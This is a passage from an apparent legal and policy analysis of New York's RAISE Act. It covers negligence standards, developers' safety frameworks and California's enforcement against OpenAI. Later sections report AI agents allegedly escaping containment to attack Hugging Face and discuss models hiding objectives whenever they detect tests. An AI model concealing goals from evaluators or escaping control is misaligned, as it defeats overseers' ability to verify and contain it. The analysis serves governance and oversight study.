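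Meta opposed the bill in 2025. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reported that Meta and IBM thought it would place unworkable burdens on small developers. Bores replied that the bill would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. The AI Alliance, to which both companies belonged, argued more carefully in its letter that small companies would suffer indirectly, by losing access to open models.

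The evidence about Google is much weaker. 張 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all lobbied against the act for a year, then announced their support a month after Hochul signed it. The article cites no source, and the timing is wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which declared their support when she signed. The article is therefore weak evidence that Google opposed the bill in 2025, or that Google and Meta support the law now.

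The debate shifted in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down because models were improving faster than safeguards. White reports the essay in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* and says other major developers backed the call. OpenAI's Sam Altman was among those who agreed.

All four companies sent representatives to a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the council that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case that we can keep [them] under human control", according to the Associated Press report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). This is stricter in one respect than the deployment limit, which did not apply to training, but Dwyer was stating a principle for developers and did not ask the state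 to enforce it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role in developing it.

Alice Friend and Shane Cahill spoke for Google and Meta, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Izaguirre quotes neither of them, but reports that the company panel stressed its focus on safety and was open to some of the council's suggestions. 張 adds that none of the four companies would promise to hold back a model automatically if it failed an independent safety test. If that account is accurate, the companies were unwilling to accept an outside limit on their releases, even after some of their leaders had called for a slowdown.

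OpenAI and Anthropic now accept legal duties to disclose, and both say that advanced AI needs regulation. Meta last took a clear position on the RAISE Act in 2025, when it opposed the bill, and Google has no well-documented position. None of the four has publicly endorsed a New York law that would let officials stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

### What the choice depends on

Much of the dispute over a ban is about whether "unreasonable risk" was a workable standard. Companies would have had to apply it to a new model before anyone had been hurt, and a court might later have had to decide whether they had applied it correctly. If nobody can apply the standard consistently, a ban will stop some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. The sponsors thought the standard was workable, and pointed to European regulation in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make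 Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. Hedger wrote that Europe's approach had harmed innovation and growth, but his letter gave no figures.

The case for disclosure depends on the frameworks binding the companies that write them. The attorney general can enforce firm promises in a framework, and such promises could achieve much of what the sponsors wanted from the deployment limit. But if a company can word its framework so that it never has to withhold a model, the pressure to release first remains.

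The last disagreement is over whether disclosure leads to stricter rules. Bailey's phrase "starting point" implies that more may follow, and Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure partly because it will inform later policy. A 2025 article in the National Law Review suggested that California might start with transparency, then add third-party evaluation and finally regulate according to risk. Illinois took the second step in 2026, becoming the first state to require third-party safety auditors. If New York's legislators stop at disclosure, they will learn more about the dangers of frontier models but will not have given the state power to prevent a dangerous release.

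## Whether a ban on unreasonable risk could be applied

The 2025 text barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it did not define "unreasonable". A company would have had to decide what the word meant before each release, and a judge might have had to decide afterward. Some readers interpreted the ban as strict liability, which makes people liable for a harm however careful they were. Others connected it with negligence, where people are liable only if they took less care than a reasonable person would have.

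The difference matters most to a careful developer. A company might test a model for six months with the best methods available, find no serious danger, release it, and then discover that it can run a billion-dollar extortion scheme on its own. The company would have broken the law under strict liability, but probably not under negligence.

### The case for strict liability

In the comparison chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck puts the deployment limit under "Strict Liability" and calls it a "strict prohibition". The wording gives her some support, because the ban did not mention what the developer knew or intended, while another subdivision of the same section forbade false statements only if they were made "knowingly". A court could infer that legislators left "knowingly" out of the ban on purpose.

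But negligence does not depend on what people know or intend either. A driver who believes that 70 miles an hour is safe on ice is still negligent, because courts ask what a reasonable driver would have done. Because the word is missing, a developer could break the law without knowing it under either reading.

The rest of the text fits strict liability badly. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, giving victims a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The institute's one-page summary of the bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. If a demolition company's blasting cracks a neighbor's wall, the company has to pay for the damage, and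 the neighbor doesn't have to show that it did anything wrong.

Under the deployment limit, the attorney general could sue before anyone was hurt, victims had no right to sue under the act, and the state had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Gluck uses the phrase "strict prohibition" for models with "critical risk" but omits "unreasonable," the word central to the dispute.

Courts are also cautious about imposing strict liability without a statute. They generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, according to Shavell's *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018). Shavell, a Harvard law professor, thinks the second condition is a mistake because it exempts common activities no matter how dangerous they are. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them, so it is unclear whether AI would count as uncommon. Legislators who wanted strict liability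 would therefore have had good reason to write it into the law.

### The case for negligence

The definition of critical harm included conditions, drawn from negligence law, on harm done by other people. These depended on what was foreseeable and on whether measures such as an "alternative design" could reasonably have prevented the harm. Zvi summarized the conditions as "if you trigger this provision you screwed up", which is roughly what a finding of negligence means.

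Those conditions did not apply to crimes that a model committed by itself, such as the extortion scheme. The strict reading is strongest for those crimes. The attorney general could have argued that the legal question was whether deployment "would create" an unreasonable risk, and that six months of testing did not change the answer. The developer could have replied that a risk is always an estimate from the available evidence, and that the evidence at release pointed to a small one. The text did not specify whose knowledge counted.

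Bores favored the negligence reading. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* recorded while the bill still required outside audits, host Nathan Labenz read out the deployment limit and asked him how a company could tell whether it had done enough. Bores replied that the law often relies on a "reasonable person standard", which he called a "totally unsatisfying answer". He said legislators have to balance people's desire for a specific law against their desire for one that keeps up with technology. He did say that a company would be "pretty clearly unreasonable" if its safety plan said it didn't care about safety.

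A court would give little weight to a podcast, but an opponent read the bill in much the same way. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, described it as a set of "ex ante reasonableness standards", meaning that the state could enforce a duty of reasonable care before any harm occurred. This is the better reading, because the ban borrowed its standard from negligence law but dropped the usual requirement that someone first be injured.

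Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave a third reading, in which the ban depended on what a company's own tests found. The bill's text contained no such condition. Under this reading, a court would have needed only to read the test results, but a company could have escaped the ban by never concluding that a risk was unreasonable.

### The balancing test

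American courts have a standard account of unreasonable risk, which comes from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that judges often consult. In *Mills v. Charles Roberts Air Conditioning Appliances*, an Arizona case, the court quoted the Restatement's definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs "what the law regards as the utility of the act" or of the way someone performs it. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence*, a law review note, reports that leading commentators and many courts define due care in terms of utility.

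The definition covers both an act and the manner of doing it, and the 2025 text had a rule for each. The deployment limit concerned the release itself, and the safeguards duty concerned whether the developer should have taken more precautions in releasing the model. A judge could have found that a model's benefits justified releasing it, but that the developer should have protected it better first.

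The best-known formula for this balancing comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. Two men from a tug that had come to move another barge adjusted the ropes holding the *Anna C*, which had five other barges tied up outside it. The row broke loose and drifted until the *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left 21 hours before the row broke loose. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its own loss.

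Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was at fault if

B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A precaution is owed if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so if one lowers the probability from P₁ to P₂, the comparison becomes

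B < (P₁ − P₂) × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He considered the short January days, the crowded wartime harbor and the likelihood that hurried crews would be careless. He also accepted that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the man had an excuse, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand's opinion applied federal maritime law, so it would not have bound a New York judge interpreting the RAISE Act, but it shows how a court can use the test without exact figures.

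### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to train a frontier model whose release would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The developer could have specialists, rather than a cheaper automated system, check a large sample of the model's answers during training. This would cost an extra $400,000 and halve the chance of that harm.

Without the specialists, the expected harm is $1 billion ÷ 1,000, or $1 million. With them, it falls to $500,000. The method costs $400,000 and reduces expected harm by $500,000, so the developer has a duty to use it. If the initial chance of disaster were only 1 in 10,000, the method would reduce expected harm by $50,000, and the developer would have no duty to use it.

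| Chance of disaster without the method | Expected harm | Expected saving | Is the method owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,250 | $800,000 | $400,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |

The model, the method and the possible disaster are the same in every row, and only the estimated probability changes. The break-even point is 1 in 1,250, so a developer that put the risk at 1 in 1,300 could skip the method, while a regulator that put it at 1 in 1,200 could call that unlawful. No existing test can distinguish those two figures. The developer could also dispute how well the method works. If it cuts the risk by a third instead of half, it saves only about $333,000 at odds of 1 in 1,000, and the developer would no longer have to use it. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization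 of Reasonable Risks*, a critique of Hand's formula, argues that even small errors in applying the formula substantially distort how much care people take.

This calculation applies to the safeguards duty. Under the deployment limit, a court would have compared the remaining risk with the value of the release. Once the developer has adopted the method, the expected harm is $500,000, so a release worth $50 million to the company and its customers would pass easily. The chance of a $1 billion disaster would have to exceed 5 percent before the expected harm outweighed that benefit. A court that considered money alone would therefore have blocked a valuable model only if disaster was fairly likely or could be far larger than the statutory minimum.

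This comparison counts the benefits to other people as well as the developer's profits. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a qualified defense of negligence law for AI, treats this as one of negligence's advantages over strict liability. Counting those benefits would also have made the deployment limit less severe than its opponents feared, because a developer could have pointed to the value of its model for millions of users.

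### Probabilities and deaths

Frazier asked how a company could establish before release that its model creates an unreasonable risk, since models can develop unexpected abilities and interact unpredictably with one another. The probability in the worked example depends on whether someone attempts an attack, the model gives real help, the safeguards fail and the attack succeeds. A developer can test whether its model gives dangerous instructions and how easily testers get past a filter, but it has much less evidence about how many people will attempt an attack or how many of them will succeed.

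Frazier expected companies to respond with ever longer reports on their tests, which he called "accountability theatre". He also doubted that state judges had the training to assess such reports. Because later courts tend to follow earlier decisions, a mistake in the first few cases could be hard to correct.

The best evidence would also come from the company under investigation. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. The 2025 text reduced this problem by requiring a detailed testing procedure and records of the results. But developers would still have chosen the tests, and harder tests could have produced evidence against them.

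Hand's test can take deaths into account, because his L stood for the "gravity" of an injury and not for a sum of money. But a court would have to put a price on a life before it could multiply a death by its probability and compare the result with $400,000. If the court counted only property, a nerve gas attack that killed 100 people and damaged no property would have an expected cost of zero, and the test would never require any precaution against it.

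Legislators chose the 2025 text's threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion to define which disasters the law covered, and the text did not tell courts to use these figures to put a dollar value on casualties. If a court did so, each casualty would count as $10 million, and an attack that killed 100 people would produce the same results as the worked example.

Expected harm is even harder to estimate for very large disasters. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz pointed out that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 100 expected deaths. At $10 million each, that is an expected harm of $1 billion, enough to justify precautions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet no developer could show that the true chance was 1 in 100,000 and not 1 in ten million, which would reduce the expected harm to $10 million. Labenz thought it very hard to give anyone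 an assurance at that level of certainty. Earlier in the conversation, Bores had said he would hope that a public company's board would be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths, but such a policy does not specify how small the chance of causing them has to be.

### How courts handle rare hazards

Industry groups objected to the standard as well as to the difficulty of measuring risk. The AI Alliance called the standard "subjective". The Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site run by the trade association CCIA, complained that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. The Reason Foundation argued that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable.

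The Reason Foundation's objection overstates the attorney general's power. The attorney general could have chosen whom to sue, but a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The standard is also not subjective in the legal sense, since it does not depend on what the developer or the official personally believes. The complaint about criteria is accurate, but it applies to much of the law. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, a reply to Frazier, Salib (2025) argued that all laws contain some vague terms, and that general standards have an advantage where nobody yet knows the best precautions.

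Developers already have to meet a standard of this kind. According to Lawfare, companies have a general duty to take reasonable care toward anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so a developer that negligently causes physical injury may have to pay damages. The 2025 text would have let the state enforce a similar standard before harm occurred, but only for the largest harms.

Courts have also ruled on very unlikely hazards. In 1966 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided a case about a freighter that spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil caught fire and damaged two other ships. Furnace oil is very hard to light on open water, so the risk was small. The court still held the freighter's operator liable, because a reasonable engineer would not have ignored a small risk of a large fire when it was easy to prevent. The judges did not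 need to know whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because stopping the leak would have cost almost nothing and the spill had no benefit.

The case is good evidence against the claim that courts cannot judge rare disasters, but it does not cover every decision under the 2025 text. A judge could have used the same reasoning against a developer that left out a cheap and well-known precaution. The method in the worked example costs $400,000, or 0.4% of the $100 million in computing that made a company a large developer. Closing a valve costs less, but a judge might still have found $400,000 a small expense for protection against mass casualties.

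By contrast, withholding a model can cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive the public of something useful, so a judge needs at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is. Regulators in many older industries can estimate such probabilities from records of accidents and equipment failures, but frontier developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. The safeguards duty would therefore have been easier to apply than the deployment limit.

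The attorney general would have had to prove a violation, so if neither side could estimate the risk, the developer would usually have won in court. The standard would have worked best in extreme cases, such as a company publishing a model's weights after its own tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In less obvious cases, the standard would mainly have hurt cautious companies that delayed safe models because their lawyers could not predict how a judge would rule.

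### The same case under the 2026 text

Under the 2026 text, the attorney general has to determine whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. That doesn't require knowing the probability of a disaster or putting a price on a life.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to having specialists supervise the training of any model that may be able to help a novice grow a dangerous virus. If the developer trains such a model without the specialists to save $400,000, it has broken the law, whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If the framework instead relies on a filter and does not mention specialists, a developer that runs the filter as described has complied with its framework, even if the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 and using specialists would have reduced expected harm by $50 million.

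| Situation | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1 in 1,000, method promised | Owed | Owed |
| Chance of 1 in 1,000, method not promised | Owed | Not owed |
| Chance of 1 in 10,000, method promised | Not owed by the balancing test, but owed if the protocol includes it | Owed |
| Chance of 1 in 10,000, method not promised | Not owed | Not owed |

The 2026 text is easier to apply because an official can compare a developer's framework with what the developer did. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore reach the same answer about whether the developer complied. But that answer depends on what the developer chose to write. A developer could promise "reasonable" supervision, and a court would then again have to decide what was reasonable.

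Courts can also apply the balancing test outside the act. Both versions preserve duties under other laws, so if a model helps someone cause a disaster, the victims can sue for negligence and argue that the developer should have paid for the specialists. But they could sue only after the harm had occurred, and they would have to prove what happened inside the company. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" when a few companies hold the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a serious crime, courts should let the victims take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He also concludes that lawsuits after the fact are not enough and that the state, or credible neutral experts, should oversee developers in advance.

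Neither version of the act requires or forbids any particular way of training a model. In the New York State Senate's copies, the 2025 text mentions knowledge distillation only to define which models the law covers, and the 2026 text mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only to count the computing that goes into a model.

The general standard in the 2025 text could still have required a developer to use an expensive training method. The term "safeguards" was broad enough to include measures taken in training, and the reference to "alternative design" suggests that legislators were thinking about how models are built. The attorney general would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable without the method. Even then, the developer could have adopted an equally effective measure instead, because, as Salib noted, the bill let companies choose their mitigations. Under the 2026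 text, a developer has to use such a method only if it has promised to.

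## Whether a developer's own framework binds its mitigations

The 2026 text lets each large developer decide which mitigations to promise, then makes it unlawful to break the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of these promises, in which a company commits in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. How much this restrains a company depends on how firmly it words the promise and whether outsiders can find out if the company breaks it.

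### From promise to penalty

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before releasing any model that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own, it will have two outside laboratories test the model. If the transparency report on such a model mentions only one laboratory, a journalist or a competitor can alert the attorney general. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had this capability and that the company released it after only one laboratory had tested it.

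A company that wants more freedom can choose softer words. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Wording in the framework | What the attorney general would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "We will not release a level 3 model until two outside laboratories have tested it" | The model was at level 3, and fewer than two laboratories had tested it |
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards to level 3 models" | The safeguards were not appropriate |
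| "We may consider outside testing of level 3 models" | Probably nothing could count as a breach |
| "We are developing safeguards for level 3 models" | No such work was under way |

The second wording would be open to argument about what is reasonable, as the 2025 text was. The third and fourth leave the company almost entirely free. The attorney general could object that a framework made up of such sentences does not describe "in detail" how the company handles its risks. But a company could describe its committees, staff and testing methods at length and still leave open the decision to release a model.

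### Thresholds, redactions and revisions

A firm promise can also depend on a vague threshold. If a company promises to withhold any model that gives criminals "severe" help, it has committed to little until someone defines "severe". Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to base their risk tiers on measurable capabilities and to include at least one tier that current models have not reached. The New York text calls for developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but does not require the thresholds to be measurable.

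The framework's wording can also determine whether a duty depends on what the model can do or on what the developer concludes it can do. If certain safeguards apply "when a model can guide a novice through growing a virus", a company that wrongly concludes its model cannot do this, and so omits the safeguards, has still broken its promise. If they apply "when we determine that a model can", the duty begins only once the company makes that finding. Some summaries of the 2025 text mistakenly describe its deployment limit as having a condition like this. Under the 2026 text, a developer can write one into its framework.

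Redactions make breaches harder to detect. Suppose a framework sets a maximum failure rate for a filter, and the company removes the figure from the public version to protect its cybersecurity. Outsiders could read in the transparency report that the filter failed in 2 percent of attempts, but they would not know whether that exceeded the maximum. The company would still have to stay within it, because the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's copy of the bill does not limit the duty to published passages. The attorney general would need to obtain the full document to show a breach.

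A developer can also loosen its framework. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The National Law Review describes a similar deadline in California. If a company dropped its promise of outside testing on 1 March, released a model without it on 2 March and published the new framework on 31 March, the public version would still include that promise for four weeks after the release.

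The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, and that leaving the old one online was misleading. The company could reply that the 30 days would serve little purpose if a change had no effect before publication. The text does not specify when a change takes effect, so a cautious company would publish first. The text also sets no standard for the justification. "Our competitors have released similar models" would apparently be enough, even though the sponsors wanted a legal limit to remove that competitive pressure. A company cannot use a revision to excuse an earlier breach. If it releases the model in breach of its framework on 2 March and changes the framework on 5 March, it has still broken the rule that applied on 2 March.

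### How firm the existing frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how companies word their commitments. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

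Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion, so most could score much higher by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied every best practice |
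|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, which includes mitigations | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. When the researchers looked for mitigations for loss of control, they typically found descriptions of open research questions instead. Few companies had built in independent checks. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

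Stelling and colleagues' findings about wording matter most for New York. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Companies also tended to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors. If every framework allows a company to release a dangerous model once a rival has released one, a single release would allow every other company to do the same.

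These scores measure frameworks against the practice of industries with decades of experience, not against a statute, so a framework that scored 18 percent could still cover all ten subjects that New York requires. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. A framework with a low score can also contain a firm promise that the attorney general could enforce.

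The companies wrote these documents before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Legal duties could make later frameworks more complete, since omitting a required subject is now a violation, but could also make them vaguer, since specific promises now carry a risk of penalties that vaguer ones avoid. New York's rule on justifications addresses one of the study's complaints. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions, and without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell sensible revisions from backsliding.

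### What a passed test can prove

Even a precise commitment may rest on a test that cannot show what the company says it shows. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this argument about behavioral tests, which examine what a model does rather than the computations inside it. A model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one whenever it recognizes a test would produce the same record, so an official could not use that record to distinguish them. More tests of the same kind would not help if the second model recognized those too.

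Seth and Sankarapu compare the access to a model that each law's claims require with the access outside evaluators normally get, and call the difference an "audit gap". Their scale of access runs from observing a model's behavior, through reading documents about it, to examining its internal workings. They gave California's SB 53 the worst of their three ratings, "Red", which means that evaluators would need a kind of access that companies do not currently give at scale. New York's framework duties closely follow California's, so the RAISE Act would presumably get the same rating.

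Companies may still be able to comply despite this rating. SB 53 and the New York text require a developer to describe how it assesses risks and to summarize the results, but they do not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say they are judging whether outsiders can verify a safety claim, not whether a company has satisfied the law. For example, a company could truthfully report that its tests found no sign of deception, and readers could mistake this for evidence that there was none.

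Some of the position paper's judgments are open to dispute. To assign the ratings, the researchers had to decide what access an evaluator should ordinarily expect. They also list civil penalties among the parts of SB 1047 that California dropped when it passed SB 53, although SB 53 has its own penalties.

One reply to the argument is that many thresholds concern what a model *can* do. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are enough to show that an ability is present. If testers get a model to break into a secure network, the model has crossed a threshold for hacking, whatever its objectives are. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may be hiding it.

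Another reply is that researchers are developing ways to look inside models. The paper cites work on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios where a model was concealing something, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to that activity, which current laws do not give outside evaluators. Other studies the paper cites found related tools unreliable, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods can close the gap by themselves yet. They propose adding these methods to the voluntary arrangements under which some companies already let outsiders test models before release.

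A developer could make its framework easier to enforce by promising to follow a procedure instead of promising that its models have a certain property. Nobody can check the promise "We will release no model with hidden objectives," but the attorney general can use the company's records to enforce "We will run these five tests and release no model that fails one." How well that second promise protects the public depends on how well the tests detect hidden objectives.

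### California's first year

The first evidence on whether a duty to follow a self-written framework works comes from California's SB 53. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

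The Midas Project's next complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May and uses to meet SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier has its own mitigations. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

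OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and put Astra in that document's highest category for hacking, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston said of companies covered by SB 53, adding that they then have to follow those rules.

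These complaints confirm part of the theory behind disclosure. A small nonprofit compared OpenAI's framework with its published reports and found a specific discrepancy without access to the company's models. But it could not find out whether OpenAI had privately assigned the tiers or whether the mitigations attached to them were in place.

In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After the attack, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office announced a subpoena at the end of that month and said it was also monitoring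 whether the wider AI industry complied with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

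The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim. But Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, though the state may count them differently, for example by the number of people misled. The injunction the state seeks could cost OpenAI much more. SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties, which may help explain why Bonta turned to older laws.

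These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power struggled to compare what the company said with what it did.

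### OpenAI's conduct under the New York text

No court has interpreted New York's 2026 text, so how it would apply to these events is open to interpretation. The question is also hypothetical, because the law does not apply to conduct before 1 January 2027.

On the facts Forlini reports, OpenAI's missing tiers would probably violate the RAISE Act. If OpenAI never assigned them, it did not comply with its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have complied with the framework, but its transparency reports still lacked a summary of the results. OpenAI could argue that its tests under the older Preparedness Framework served the same purpose. That defense is plausible for hacking but weak for loss of control if, as the Midas Project says, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. A missing tier for harmful manipulation might not matter, since New York's definition of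 catastrophic risk does not list manipulation among the ways such harm can arise.

When a developer has two safety documents, it may also be unclear which one binds it. The RAISE Act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", not by its title. The attorney general could therefore argue that promises in the Preparedness Framework bind OpenAI too, especially since the company calls that document the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI could reply that the law refers to one framework and that the company has identified which document that is. A company could avoid the dispute by putting every commitment it intends to keep in a single document.

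Separately, according to the complaint by the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI publicly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments strong enough to contain them.

Whether New York could enforce such assurances would depend on where OpenAI wrote them down. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that experimental models run only in sandboxes with no internet access, connecting such a model to the internet would be a violation, even if nothing went wrong. If the statement appeared only in a separate article that did not count as part of the framework, OpenAI could change its practice without breaking an enforceable promise. But if OpenAI kept describing sealed sandboxes in the article after abandoning them, it could violate the ban on false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the good-faith exception applied.

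The attack on Hugging Face would test other parts of the law. The New York text contains no general duty to keep models contained, so an experimental model's escape does not in itself breach it. OpenAI would be in breach if its framework promised constant monitoring of test environments and the company did not provide it. OpenAI might not have to report the attack, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the complaint's summary of the attack mentions neither. The company would have to file a report if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 2025 text would have covered the attack more easily, because it counted autonomous behavior that no user had requested as an incident when that behavior was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

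### Thresholds that depend on a forecast

A developer can also tie a threshold to its own expectations. In an invented example, a framework requires stricter security once AI systems double the speed of the company's research, or once the company expects them to. In April the company reports that its research has sped up only slightly. In June it announces that it has met the threshold because it expects future models to cause the doubling. An outside evaluator with access to internal data then concludes that the research had already doubled in speed by March.

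Meeting the threshold would not violate the New York text. The violation would be failing to apply the stricter security from that point on.

If the evaluator is right, the attorney general could argue that the duty began in March rather than June. That argument would fail if the framework left the company to determine whether the threshold had been met. A threshold that covers expected progress can apply earlier than one based only on measurements, but it depends on the company's forecast, which outsiders can rarely check.

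The attorney general could ask whether the April report contained false statements. The evaluator's disagreement would not prove a violation, since the company could answer that it had made a reasonable estimate in good faith. The company could also argue that the speed of AI research is not itself a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If the report suggested that the company had not reached a threshold when it had, the attorney general could then rely on the separate ban on misleading statements about compliance with a framework.

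The evaluator in this example could challenge the company only because the company had shared internal data with it. The company could also require the evaluator to remove evidence from its report as a condition of access. The law's limits on redactions would not prevent this, because they apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Another company could refuse access without breaking the New York law, unless its own framework promised it.

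## Whether New York will return to limits on deployment

When the 2026 text takes effect, state employees will start comparing what developers promise with what they do. The act will not let them block a release because a model is too dangerous, but they can change what developers have to disclose. Their findings could also persuade legislators to pass a stricter law.

### Offices and staff

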